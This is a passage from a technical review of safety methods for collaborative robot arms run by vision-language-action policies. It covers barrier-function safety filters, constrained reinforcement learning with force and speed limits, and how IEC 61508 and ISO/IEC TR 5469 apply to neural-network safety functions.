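*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, June 2026) derives a barrier of this kind from the SSM rule, $h=d_{\min}-C$, where $C$ is a required gap of 0.25 m and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between person and robot that the filter predicts if the arm stops now. In the prediction, the arm continues at its current speed for a reaction time of 0.15 s and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the person keeps their currently measured acceleration.

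Suppose an arm moves toward a person at 1.0 m/s while the person walks toward it at 1.6 m/s. If the person keeps walking at that speed, the gap shrinks by 1.23 m before the arm stops, so the arm has to start braking when they are 1.48 m apart. If the person is already slowing down at 2 m/s², 1.18 m is enough, provided they keep slowing down.

The group tested two controllers on a simulated UR10e over 15,000 s, using recorded human motion. One could leave its planned path freely to avoid the person, while the other slowed down along the path and could deviate from it only within a narrow tube. The baseline was a standard SSM module that only slows or stops the arm.

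| | Standard SSM | Barrier, free to deviate | Barrier, slowing within a tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Mean speed relative to plan | 0.15 | not applicable | 0.81 |

The arm that was free to deviate from its path finished the most laps, but it missed more than a third of its waypoints and swung into the operator's workspace while evading. Slowing along the path is the better choice for a cobot, because an evasive motion can take the arm somewhere the integrator never checked for clamping. Standard SSM did very badly, but the barrier function may explain only part of the difference. The group assumed a constant human speed of 1.6 m/s, which is used only in the standard SSM formula. At that speed, standard SSM has to stop the arm whenever a person is within 0.49 m, even if they are standing still. Much of the gain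 probably comes from measuring how people move, which a simpler SSM module could also do.

When no command satisfies all the constraints, the controller brakes as hard as the motors allow and stops advancing along the path. If the solver fails to finish within the 2 ms control period, the arm repeats its previous command. That happened in 0.0004 percent of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels only 2 mm during one repeated command, but a certifier would want to know how many overruns can occur in a row.

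In tests on the real robot, the barrier value sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had approached too suddenly for the arm to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing $C$ to allow for such cases. Their conclusion that the method mathematically guarantees safety therefore holds only for people who accelerate as predicted.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

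These methods need the positions of obstacles as numbers, whereas a VLA works directly from camera images. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a safety constraint layer between the VLA and the arm. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image to identify the single obstacle most likely to be in the way. A detector locates it, depth cameras measure its shape, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper, and a barrier function keeps the two apart. The correction itself takes 0.356 ms.

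The filter locates the obstacle once, so it can't follow anything that moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to tell the target from the obstacles. In the VLA π0.5, a single attention head (a component that weights parts of the image) reliably picks out the object the policy is about to grasp. Their filter reads this signal at every step, treats every other tracked object as an obstacle and updates all the positions. Both teams tested π0.5 in simulation on four sets of tasks.

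| Test | Controller | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles | π0.5 alone | 82.9% | 57.8% |
| Fixed obstacles | With Hu and colleagues' filter | 31.1% | 67.5% |
| Moving obstacles | π0.5 alone | 76.3% | 69.4% |
| Moving obstacles | Filter that locates obstacles once | 70.8% | 63.5% |
| Moving obstacles | With Park and colleagues' filter | 26.9% | 69.1% |

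Avoiding obstacles can help the policy finish, since a toppled carton may hide the target. Even so, the better filters left a collision in more than a quarter of episodes. Hu and colleagues prove that if the ellipsoid fully encloses the obstacle, the gripper cannot hit it. But to remove noise, their software discards the 20 percent of measured points farthest from the centre, which may include a real handle or corner. They attribute the remaining collisions to this noise removal, to wrongly identified or located obstacles, and to parts of the arm that the safety filter ignores. The safety filter also sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, where the policy behaved erratically and could not finish the task.

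Neither filter would protect a worker. The moving obstacles in Park's tests were objects, which the researchers deliberately moved more slowly than the arm. The detector had learned to find objects that a robot can handle, so it might not detect a hand. The design also makes the filter depend on the policy, so if the policy mistook a gloved hand for its target, the filter would remove the hand from the list of obstacles. Gripper commands go unchecked, so the arm can still drop what it is holding.

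### What the proofs assume

SARA shield's proof requires the error and delay in the person's measured position to stay within known bounds. Thumm's group measured the position with a laboratory motion-tracking system. If a factory camera takes 50 ms longer than the assumed delay, a hand can be 8 cm closer than the filter calculates. If the camera misses the hand, the proof does not cover contact with it. Certifying that the camera detects people reliably is a separate problem.

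The 1.6 m/s limit on human movement comes from a standard on where to place safeguards. A worker who grabs at a falling part may move a hand faster. At 2.5 m/s for 0.3 s, the hand would end up 27 cm outside the computed region. The energy check also assumes that the person does not actively move into the arm, so it counts only the arm's speed. If a hand moves at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 0.42 m/s, the closing speed is almost five times the speed the filter checked. The same paper does not call a rival method "provably safe", partly because that method assumes that the person stands still.

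The filter also needs an accurate robot model. If the gripper holds a 2 kg part that is missing from the model, the effective mass at the gripper rises from about 4.3 to 6.3 kg, and the arm carries nearly 50% more energy than the filter computes. An accurate map of fixed surfaces matters even more. If the map omits a trolley, the filter may class a contact beside it as free when the person would be clamped against it. With an edged tool, the limit for clamping is about one nineteenth of the limit for free contact. A similar error occurs if the gripper holds a sharp workpiece but the filter's settings describe a blunt gripper.

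Finally, the proof covers the equations but not the code that implements them, so a programming error, a memory fault or a late result can break the guarantee. SARA shield takes 0.41 ms on average, well within a 6 ms cycle, but an occasional run could take much longer. Park's filter averages 49.3 ms in a 50 ms cycle on a powerful workstation, which leaves almost no slack.

### What certification would take

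A certifier would have to assess the filter as a safety function, together with its sensors and stopping circuit. To meet the usual PL d target, the developer would need a sufficiently reliable person-tracking system, and payload and surface data that the policy's software can't change. The developer would also have to build the filter's software using the process in IEC 61508 or ISO 13849 and provide evidence of its longest possible computation time. If a result arrived late, separate hardware would have to trigger a stop. SARA shield suits this requirement because a verified stop is always available, whereas Parma's controller would need a different response to overruns. Thumm's group notes that no ISO standard gives force limits for sharp tools, so the developer would have to defend the thresholds from the animal-tissue experiments.

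Thumm's group, which developed SARA shield, calls it certifiable because it allows for delays and measurement errors and uses formal methods, but the group reports no certificate. None of the groups behind the other filters reports a certificate or names a certified product. Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate that the arm will avoid collisions.

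Without certification, an integrator can't use the filter to justify raising the speed limit in the safety controller. A cell assessed for 0.25 m/s stays at 0.25 m/s, so most of the speed in SARA shield's comparison is unavailable for now. The filter can still slow the arm before it reaches a limit, which prevents some nuisance stops, and it can reduce how often the arm touches people or knocks things over. The integrator should run it on the policy's side of the gateway, where a software crash can interrupt production but can't change a safety setting.

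## Training policies to keep within force and speed limits

A safety filter can reject a dangerous motion, but the policy may propose it again a second later, and every rejection slows production. Training changes what the policy proposes, which can make violations rarer, contact gentler and protective stops less frequent. It can't guarantee any of this, because a worker can always create a situation unlike those in the training data. Hu and colleagues add that a policy trained to avoid violations still has no explicit boundary when it runs. The integrator therefore keeps the monitored limits set by the risk assessment, even when training results are good.

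### Screening demonstrations

Most VLAs first learn by imitation, so they pick up the speed and force of the people who steered the arm. An integrator can discard every demonstration in which the arm exceeded the cell's monitored speed or pressed harder than the force limit. Speed is easy to check because robots already record their joint positions, but measuring force requires a fast sensor. With the values that Svarny and colleagues used for a UR10e clamping a hand (15 kg and 75,000 N/m), the force peaks $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{m/k}$, or about 22 ms, after contact. If the arm rebounds, the impact is over after 44 ms, so a log with 20 readings a second could miss it.

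Screening also removes any examples of the arm backing off after pressing too hard. One remedy is to collect corrections while the policy runs. *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (2026) describes Compliant Residual DAgger, in which a person corrects the robot through a compliant interface. A second, force-aware policy then learns to add those corrections to the first policy's actions.

Even a gentle demonstration can teach the wrong force. If a person guides a robot's fingers by hand to press on a part, the recorded positions stop at the part's surface, so a policy that copies them touches the part without pressing. Another method, DexForce, uses the measured contact force to reconstruct a target position that would produce the same pressure. With a controller that acts like a spring of stiffness $K$, the target is

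$$x_d = x + \frac{F}{K}.$$

At a stiffness of 500 N/m, a target 2 cm inside the part produces 10 N of force. If someone later raises the stiffness to 5,000 N/m, the same target produces 100 N.

### Policies that use force and control stiffness

A controller that holds a fixed position pushes harder and harder against an obstacle. An impedance controller behaves like a spring and damper, so the arm yields when something resists it. If the target is 5 cm beyond a trapped hand, the arm presses with about 100 N at a stiffness of 2,000 N/m, and with 15 N at 300 N/m. However, a soft arm is bad at inserting a tight peg, so a single stiffness rarely suits a whole task. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, December 2025) gives this conflict between position and force as the reason most learned methods output a reference position, force or stiffness and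 leave the motor torques to a conventional controller.

Ordinary demonstrations record where the arm went but not how stiff it should have been. Some methods infer stiffness from how much the demonstrations differ. If ten people took different paths at some point in the task, accuracy probably didn't matter there and the arm can be soft. But the paths may also differ because the object was in a different place each time. *VIDP* (Khalil, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) fits a model that accounts for the layout of the scene, then converts the remaining variation into stiffness. Its policy outputs position and stiffness together and needs no force sensor. On real robots it completed more tasks than controllers with a fixed stiffness, pressed less hard than stiff ones and followed its path more accurately than soft ones.

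Other developers feed force measurements into the policy. *ForceVLA* (2025) combines six-axis force and torque readings with features extracted from images and language, and comes with a dataset covering five tasks. Later models differ mainly in how they use the readings. *FAVLA* (2026) uses a large, slow network to process images and language and a smaller one to correct the motion at a higher rate using the latest force data. It averaged a success rate of 88.8 percent on real robots, with lower peak contact forces than earlier force-aware models. *FR-VLA* (2026) estimates from the images and instruction when force is relevant, so that readings taken in free motion influence the arm less.

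Policies can also output force. *ForceVLA2* (2026) controls force and position together, and reports gains in success rate of 48.0 percent over π0 and 35.0 percent over π0.5 across five tasks, along with fewer arm overloads. *FAWAM* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict the force and torque that each action should produce. If the sensor reading differs, a correction module adjusts the action during execution. The paper reports a 21.25 percent gain in success rate over existing force-aware models. *FD-VLA* (2026) needs no force sensor during operation because it infers force from images and the robot's state. That saves money, but a hand hidden behind the gripper may not affect the inferred force.

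These results concern tools and workpieces, and most of them measure task success. The survey by Heng Zhang and colleagues counts a task as contact-rich only if it requires sustained contact, which excludes brief impacts, so most of the methods it covers were not designed for an arm that accidentally hits a worker. A soft controller helps less in that case because it doesn't make the arm lighter or slower at the moment of impact, so the first peak of force stays about the same. It does reduce how hard the arm presses afterwards, which matters if the worker's hand is trapped.

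If the policy sets the stiffness, a conventional program should cap both the stiffness and the distance between the target and the arm's measured position. With caps of 2,000 N/m and 5 cm, the steady pressing force stays at or below about 100 N. The safety controller's force limit is still needed because neither cap is a certified function.

### Penalties and cost limits

A straightforward way to discourage violations in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The policy then maximises the total of $r_t - w\,c_t$, where $r_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is the penalty for any violation and $w$ is a fixed weight. The weight determines how much task reward offsets a violation. If finishing a task gives a reward of 1 and each violation subtracts 0.1, a policy still gains 0.1 by finishing with nine violations.

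It is hard to choose the right weight for a penalty on safety interventions. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) penalised a simulated mobile robot each time a safety filter intervened. A penalty of 0.01 did not change the number of interventions. At 0.1, the robot learned to put avoiding them above everything else, and its performance collapsed.

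Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the weight with a limit. The policy has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. The usual method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. After each round, the software measures the policy's average cost $J_c$ and sets

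$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. While the policy exceeds the limit, the penalty grows. Once the cost falls below the limit, the penalty shrinks and the policy can pursue the task again.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied this method to VLAs that control a mobile robot with an arm in simulated homes. It defined five kinds of violation, each with a cost of 1: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that had left the camera's view, damaging fragile items, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. It trained the policies for 15 to 25 million steps in scenes designed to provoke these violations. The table gives the success rate and average cost per episode for three ways of training the same initial model.

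| Task | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 86.5%, cost 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, cost 43.4 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Over the three tasks, the cost limit reduced violations by 83.58 percent compared with training for the task alone, and success rates rose slightly. The fixed penalty did not help in the pick-up task. The cost limit also reduced violations in scenes where nearly every attempt failed. There, the constrained policy had an average cost of 2.2, against 71.7 for the policy trained on task reward alone. Limiting violations during failed attempts matters for cobots because a worker is most likely to reach in when something has gone wrong.

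The remaining violations are partly a result of the design. Borong Zhang's group set the limit at 20 percent of the cost that the task-only policy reached, which for finding an object was about 11.6. The limit was therefore about 2.3, and a policy with an average cost of 1.9 satisfied it. The training scenes mattered too: without the deliberately hazardous ones, the cost of finding an object was 5.0. When the group changed the colours in the find-and-pick-up scenes, the cost rose from 9.0 to 15.3. (The 9.0 comes from the robustness test, which gives a slightly higher baseline than the main results.)

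None of the five violations involves hitting a person, and the cost records only that a violation happened, not its force in newtons. The group also ran the policy on a physical two-armed robot for one pick-up task, and it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation.

### Average cost and peak force

Suppose a policy touches a trapped hand 100 times, 99 times at 50 N and once at 500 N. The average force is

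$$\frac{99\times 50+500}{100}=54.5\ \text{N},$$

which is far below the 140 N limit for a clamped hand, although one contact was more than three times over it.

| Rule | Result for the 100 contacts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Average force at most 140 N | 54.5 N | Yes |
| At least 99 percent of contacts within 140 N | 99 percent | Yes |
| Every contact within 140 N | Highest contact 500 N | No |

The average rule would allow one contact in five at 500 N, as long as the others stayed at 50 N. PFL limits apply to each contact, so a constraint on expected cost does not show that a cell complies with them. Constraining the number of violations is better, and a limit of zero would in principle forbid them all. But the training software can only estimate the violation rate from simulated contacts. After 10,000 contacts without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95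 percent confidence. In a cell with 500 contacts a day, that would be about one violation a week.

A useful force constraint also has to account for time. Heng Zhang and colleagues recommend a force envelope, which limits the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse (force accumulated over time). These limits vary by task phase or workspace region. They add that contact force limits are hard to turn into one smooth mathematical guarantee, because the equations of motion change abruptly when the arm goes from free motion to impact, sticking or sliding.

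Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, tried to train on the worst moment instead of the average. Their method assigns each situation $s$ a margin $\ell(s)$ that is positive when the situation is safe and negative when it isn't. The value of a situation is the worst margin that the best available policy would still encounter:

$$V(s)=\max_\pi\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \gamma^t\,\ell(s_t).$$

If the margin were 140 N minus the contact force, the 99 gentle contacts would each score 90 N and the hard one −360 N, so the minimum would be −360 N. A second network, the safety critic, learns to estimate this minimum. Where its estimate is well above zero, the policy trains on the task reward alone, and elsewhere it trains only to return to safety.

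In a simulated task where a Franka arm had to reach past a cylinder, the average cost was 45.0 without safety training, 13.4 with SafeVLA's method and 3.5 with the new method. The share of runs that reached the goal without a violation was 10, 34 and 45 percent respectively, so even with the new method, more than half of the runs missed the goal or had a violation. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57 percent relative to SafeVLA across five benchmarks, but the reductions in their results table range from 21 to 74 percent and average about 47.

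The method still can't enforce a force limit, because the margins come from a vision-language model that scores camera images by answering questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, and force is barely visible in an image. The critic takes the worst moment over time but averages over the random outcomes of an action, so it can underestimate a rare bad outcome. The critic also needs enough near-violations to learn from, and Tayal and Nambi have not yet validated the method on a physical robot.

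*Vision-Language-Action Safety* points out that unsafe exploration on a real arm has physical consequences, unlike a language model's bad text. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids this by training a VLA inside a world model, a network that predicts the video that would follow an action. *SafeDojo* estimates task progress and collision risk from these predictions and applies a cost limit to them. The policy's safety then depends on how well the world model predicts contact, which is often the hardest part to see on camera.

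### Training inside a safety filter

Another way to avoid harmful exploration is to let the policy propose any action during training and filter its proposals before they reach the robot. SARA shield, which allows a step only if it has verified a stopping motion that can follow it, began as such a filter. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, trained a simulated six-jointed arm to reach random goals beside a replayed recording of a person working at the table. The policy chose a new target five times a second, and the filter checked the motion 250 times a second.

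Without the filter, the moving arm hit the person in about 20 percent of episodes, which would be about 1,200 collisions over a 6,000-episode training run. A large penalty for collisions did not improve training. With the filter, the moving arm never hit the person. Both policies reached the goal in about 65 percent of episodes, and in most of the filtered policy's failures the person was blocking the goal or walked into the stationary arm. In a second experiment, the person stood in the arm's direct path. The filtered policy learned to go around the person because collisions no longer cut its episodes short, while the unfiltered policy never learned to do so and still collided in about 25 percent of episodes late in training.

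*Human-Robot Gym* turned this set-up into a benchmark of eight tasks with recorded human motion and trained policies on six of them. The policies learned to reach and to pick and place, and had partial success in lifting a board with a person and handing over an object. They failed to take an object from a person or to stack blocks with one. In the lifting task, policies did only slightly worse with human movements not seen in training. The tasks were simulated and used a small set of recordings, but the results show that the main obstacles were handling objects and responding to human movement, not the filter.

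A filter that keeps stopping the arm still makes it a poor co-worker. In the 2023 study, Thumm and colleagues found that a policy trained behind the filter triggered it on 2.5 percent of its actions. They tested two ways to change an action before the filter had to brake. Replacement draws random actions until one passes the check. Projection looks for the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed:

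$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\ \lVert a-a_\pi\rVert^2,$$

where $a_\pi$ is the policy's action and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions that are safe in situation $s$. For a robot arm this exact problem is expensive, so their version draws a straight line from the gripper to its intended position and cuts the line short before it enters the region the person could reach. Both methods reduced interventions to about 0.25 percent of actions. Replacement cost no performance and projection very little. The same reduction in a cell that loses 20 minutes a shift to stops would save 18 of them.

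On the same task, the group tried constrained reinforcement learning with a cost for each filter intervention. Even after extensive tuning, they found no policy that both reached the goals and triggered the filter less often, which they attribute to the complexity of the human-robot task. SafeVLA later succeeded with a different robot, task and cost, so an integrator can't assume that a cost limit will work in a particular cell.

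### When the filter changes or disappears

A policy trained with a safety filter can come to depend on it. Suppose the filter reduces the robot's speed towards a hand to 0.1 m/s whether the policy proposes 1.0 m/s or 0.3 m/s. Both proposals earn the same reward, so training does not favour the slower one. Researchers call this action aliasing.

When a safety filter corrects a policy's actions during training, what the policy learns depends on which action the training software stores. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own behaviour, must store the action the policy proposed. Off-policy algorithms, which can learn from any recorded behaviour, may instead store the corrected action and so treat the filter as an expert to imitate. Storing the proposed action teaches the policy what happens when the filter is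 always there to correct it.

Training a policy behind a safety filter is harmless as long as the filter is always there. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained and deployed behind the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. *FAITH* (2026) also leaves safety to the filter and keeps it out of the task reward entirely. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, because the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections by that particular filter.

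*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) shows that a policy trained behind a safety filter can become unsafe when the filter is removed. In simulation, three robots had to avoid one another and four obstacles. Without the filter, one policy collided in 98.3 percent of episodes. A policy trained with a second method, which stayed closer to the actions in its data, collided in 8.0 percent. When the researchers added a training term that teaches the policy to reproduce the filter's corrections, neither policy collided in this setting. In a crowd of 16 robots, which they had not trained for, the policies with the extra term collided in 2 to 13 percent of episodes, while those without it collided in every episode.

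These were simple robots, not arms working beside people, but a cobot cell's filter can be changed as well as removed. An integrator might increase the required gap from 0.25 to 0.40 m, correct the tool's shape or add a newly installed fixture to the map. A policy that had learned to work just outside the old gap would then often move the arm inside the new one, and the arm would keep stopping. The integrator should therefore store the filter's version and settings with the policy, and retrain or at least retest the policy when either changes.

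The filter could also crash. The certified safety controller would still enforce its limits, but a policy that had relied on the filter would reach those limits far more often. In a PFL cell, the robot would also touch people more often and at up to the full permitted speed. Training the policy on the corrected actions reduces this problem, as does stopping the cell whenever the filter stops responding.

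## Using machine learning inside a safety function

Training, safety filters and second-model checks can improve a policy's behavior, but conventional safety functions have so far had final control over the robot. Some developers want a neural network to perform the safety function itself, for example by detecting people in camera images and triggering the protective stop. Discussions of AI and machine safety often conflate this with the much easier question of whether AI may drive a machine that conventional safety functions protect.

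*Artificial Intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that non-AI safety functions protect, and as a tool for designing safety functions. A network that detects people is an example of the first use, and a VLA in a cobot cell of the second. The report sets no requirements, but it gives the fullest account of how machine learning relates to IEC 61508.

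### What IEC 61508 requires of software

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones. Engineers can't predict when a particular relay will wear out, but they can estimate how often relays fail. A systematic failure has a fixed cause, such as a design mistake, and recurs under the same conditions until somebody changes the design or procedure. Software doesn't wear out, so all its failures are systematic. The failure rates that engineers calculate for PL d or SIL 2 therefore cover only hardware, and developers control software errors through the development process they follow.

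Part 3 of the standard describes that way of working. Developers first write down what the software must do to keep people safe. They trace each requirement back to the hazard behind it and forward into the design, code and tests. They also choose techniques from tables that become more demanding at higher integrity levels. The resulting grade, called systematic capability, runs from SC 1 to SC 4 and expresses confidence that the software is free enough of design errors for a given SIL. A SIL 2 function normally needs SC 2 software.

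A laser scanner fits this scheme well. If the requirement is to signal a stop whenever a beam measures less than 1.40 m, an assessor can find the comparison in the code and the test at 1.39 m that checks it.

### Why a trained network does not fit

With a camera and a neural network, the corresponding requirement is to stop when a person comes within 1.40 m, but nobody can write down what a person looks like in pixels. The developer instead collects labelled images, which take the place of the specification. ISO/IEC points out that individual behaviours then can't be traced back to a statement. If the network misses a kneeling worker, an assessor can't identify a requirement that the developer forgot and can only examine the images, which may include few kneeling workers.

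In ordinary software, a developer can add a check for one hazard and test it separately. In a learned detector, fixing one hazard can weaken protection against another. For example, retraining the detector with 5,000 added images of kneeling workers changes the same parameters that detect gloved hands.

Reading a neural network's code doesn't help much in assessing its safety. The code consists mostly of multiplications and additions with few branches, so a single image may execute nearly every line. Executing every branch therefore shows only that the arithmetic runs, whereas in an ordinary program it means the tests have at least reached every decision the programmer wrote.

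A trained network's errors are systematic, although they can look random because the scenes it encounters vary. With fixed parameters, it usually gives the same output for the same image, so if it misses a worker in one scene, it will usually miss that worker again when the scene recurs. Two channels can protect against a random hardware fault because both seldom fail at once, but two copies of one network that receive the same image will both miss the same person.

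### Which of the standard's techniques still apply

ISO/IEC went through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 line by line. Its main finding is that a network has two parts that need different treatment. The libraries and machine code that run it are ordinary software, so the usual techniques apply to them. The difficulties arise with the trained model.

| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Applied to a trained model |
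|---|---|
| Tracing safety requirements forwards | Sometimes difficult, because nobody can list every case, such as a person in a wheelchair |
| Coding standards | Very difficult |
| Full coverage of statements and branches | Possible, but less informative than for ordinary code |
| Formal proof | Possible for parts, hardly for a whole application |
| Probabilistic testing | Possible, with a target probability and a systematically specified test set |
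| Independent monitor | Possible, using conventional software or a differently trained network |

However, the report notes that existing standards for safety sensors break a function such as detecting people into measurable parts, for example a number of pixels or samples that must return a value within a stated tolerance. A developer can apply these criteria to a neural network as well as to a laser sensor.

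For many other techniques, the tables contain only a remark that the technique also applies to AI, with no explanation of how. The tables are useful for identifying where problems are likely, but they don't give a developer enough detail to build a detector.

### Usage levels and technology classes

The report gives an example scheme that classifies AI by what it does in the system, called the usage level, and by how well existing methods can assure it.

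| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a cobot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can decide automatically | A network that triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, cannot decide | A network that looks for faults in a sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A model that drafts code for the protective stop |
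| B2 | Used only in development, and the function cannot decide automatically | A model that drafts code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI that changes how often the safety function has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and segregated so that it has no effect | A policy that can only send joint targets |

The technology class describes how well developers can assure the safety of an AI technology. Class I covers AI that they can build and review under existing functional safety standards, such as a simple linear model whose few parameters an engineer can check. Class II covers AI for which those standards leave gaps, but developers can identify additional methods to fill them. Class III covers AI for which no known set of methods is sufficient.

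Combining the levels with the classes gives the report's most useful result. At Level D, the existing standards apply whatever the class, so an integrator may use even a model that no one can interpret. At every other level, Class III has no known route to acceptable risk. Level D is also the only level that allows a model to keep learning after installation.

### Three cases in a cobot cell

The first case is a VLA that drives an arm under an independent safety controller. No developer has assembled methods that would move a VLA into Class II, so it belongs in Class III for now, and the cell is acceptable under this scheme only if the VLA sits at Level D. That level is open to question because the report's example of Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate, meaning how often a safety system has to act. A clumsy VLA that causes 40 protective stops a shift raises the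 demand rate and so fits the Level C example.

A changed demand rate matters if the risk assessment relied on demands being rare. If the assessment assumes that the policy may command the worst motion at any moment, and the relays are rated for as many stops as the policy could cause, extra demands do not invalidate the assessment. Together with the segregation of the policy's computer from the safety controller, this supports Level D. An assessment that uses the policy's good record to justify a weaker safety function moves the VLA up to Level C, where the scheme has no provisions for Class III.

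If the same VLA also sets the payload value, it moves to Level A1, because its output becomes an input to the safety function and a wrong value can hide force on a worker's hand. Level C doesn't apply, because the report limits it to AI whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk. At 60 picks an hour, the limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour allows about one dangerous payload error in 60 million picks, even if nothing else in the function ever fails. The VLA returns to Level D if it cannot change the payload setting.

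A network that detects people and triggers the stop is also at Level A1, but it is a narrower and better-understood component. ISO/IEC analyses a similar example, a mobile robot in a warehouse. A network estimates the distance to everything in view from camera images, conventional software turns these estimates into a 3D picture, and a conventional check stops the motors if something is too close. Only the network and its depth image need special treatment.

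The report puts this network in Class II. It lists questions the developer must answer, such as what happens if the warehouse differs from the training images and how many images are enough. But it covers only one property, verifiability, in detail, and the criteria for that property, such as "test plans" and "predetermined stopping criteria", include no numbers. The Class II label therefore depends on work the developer still has to do.

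### Architectures that contain a network's errors

The report describes three architectures for limiting the effect of a network's errors. The first adds a conventional back-up function, as in Simplex, with a monitor that may also watch the network's inputs and internal states. In the second, a conventional supervisor keeps the network's output within a range that is always safe. The third uses several different, redundant networks that vote.

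The back-up and supervision patterns suit a learned policy very well, and a cobot's safety controller already combines them, but they work poorly for a people detector. Stopping the arm is a good back-up, but something has to trigger the stop. A network that misses a worker gives the same output as it does for an empty room, so a monitor could recognise the mistake only by detecting the worker itself.

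Supervision works for a detector only if the supervisor can keep the robot safe whatever the detector outputs. Suppose a conventional limit holds the arm to 0.31 m/s, the maximum speed allowed for a light arm that could trap a hand, and the network may only slow it further. If the network misses a person, contact may happen more often, but it can't be any harder than the limit allows, so the network no longer performs a safety function.

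Redundancy is the remaining option for a detector that must work at full speed. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presented the draft of the report with redundancy as the option for cases where neither a back-up nor safe limits exist. The published version instead treats the three as alternatives that can also be combined. The draft's order is more useful to an integrator, because redundancy is the only one of the three that relies on networks being right.

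### Three million failure-free hours

If the development process can't show that a network is good enough, testing might. Assume that dangerous failures arrive independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below $10^{-6}$, the upper end of the PL d range, a tester needs

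$$e^{-\lambda T}\le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T\ \ge\ \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^{-6}}\ \approx\ 3.0\times 10^{6}\ \text{hours},$$

which is about 342 years on one machine. One dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, and two raise it to 6.3 million. If the sensor, the logic and the stopping circuit already use up half of the permitted rate, the network has to fit into the other half, and the failure-free test doubles to 6 million hours.

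A network whose dangerous failure rate is only just below the limit will almost certainly fail this test. At half the limit, $5\times10^{-7}$ per hour, it has a 22 percent chance of running three million hours without a dangerous failure, and at $10^{-7}$ per hour the chance is 74 percent. The test is therefore worth starting only if the detector is several times better than required.

Conventional software does not have to pass this statistical test, because IEC 61508 lets its developers rely on process evidence. Whether statistical evidence can replace process evidence is disputed. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that statistical techniques could in theory evaluate black-box software, but that their use for safety-related software remains controversial. The calculation also treats systematic errors as random, which is defensible only to the extent that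 the scenes that trigger them occur at random. The result applies only to the environment tested. For example, testing a detector for three million hours in a bright hall does not establish its failure rate in a dim one. ISO/IEC accepts statistical evaluation if the test data are similar enough to the data in operation, but notes that it gives a confidence interval and no hard upper bound on the error rate.

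### Testing per demand

A detector matters only when somebody approaches, so a tester can count approaches instead of hours. If a worker comes within range ten times an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour becomes 10⁻⁷ per approach, and the tester needs 30 million approaches without a miss. Waiting for them in the cell would take the same three million hours, but staging one every ten seconds on a test rig would take about nine and a half years, or under six months on 20 rigs.

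Recorded images are far quicker to process, but only distinct situations count as independent tests. A camera recording 30 images a second produces 30 million in 278 hours, but if they all show the same few workers in the same overalls, they provide only a handful of such tests.

For safety functions that act at most once a year, IEC 61508 sets SIL 2 at between one failure in 100 and one in 1,000 demands. Testing at the one-in-100 end would be easy, since about 300 failure-free trials would demonstrate it. A cobot whose worker reaches in all day falls outside this category because its safety function acts far more than once a year.

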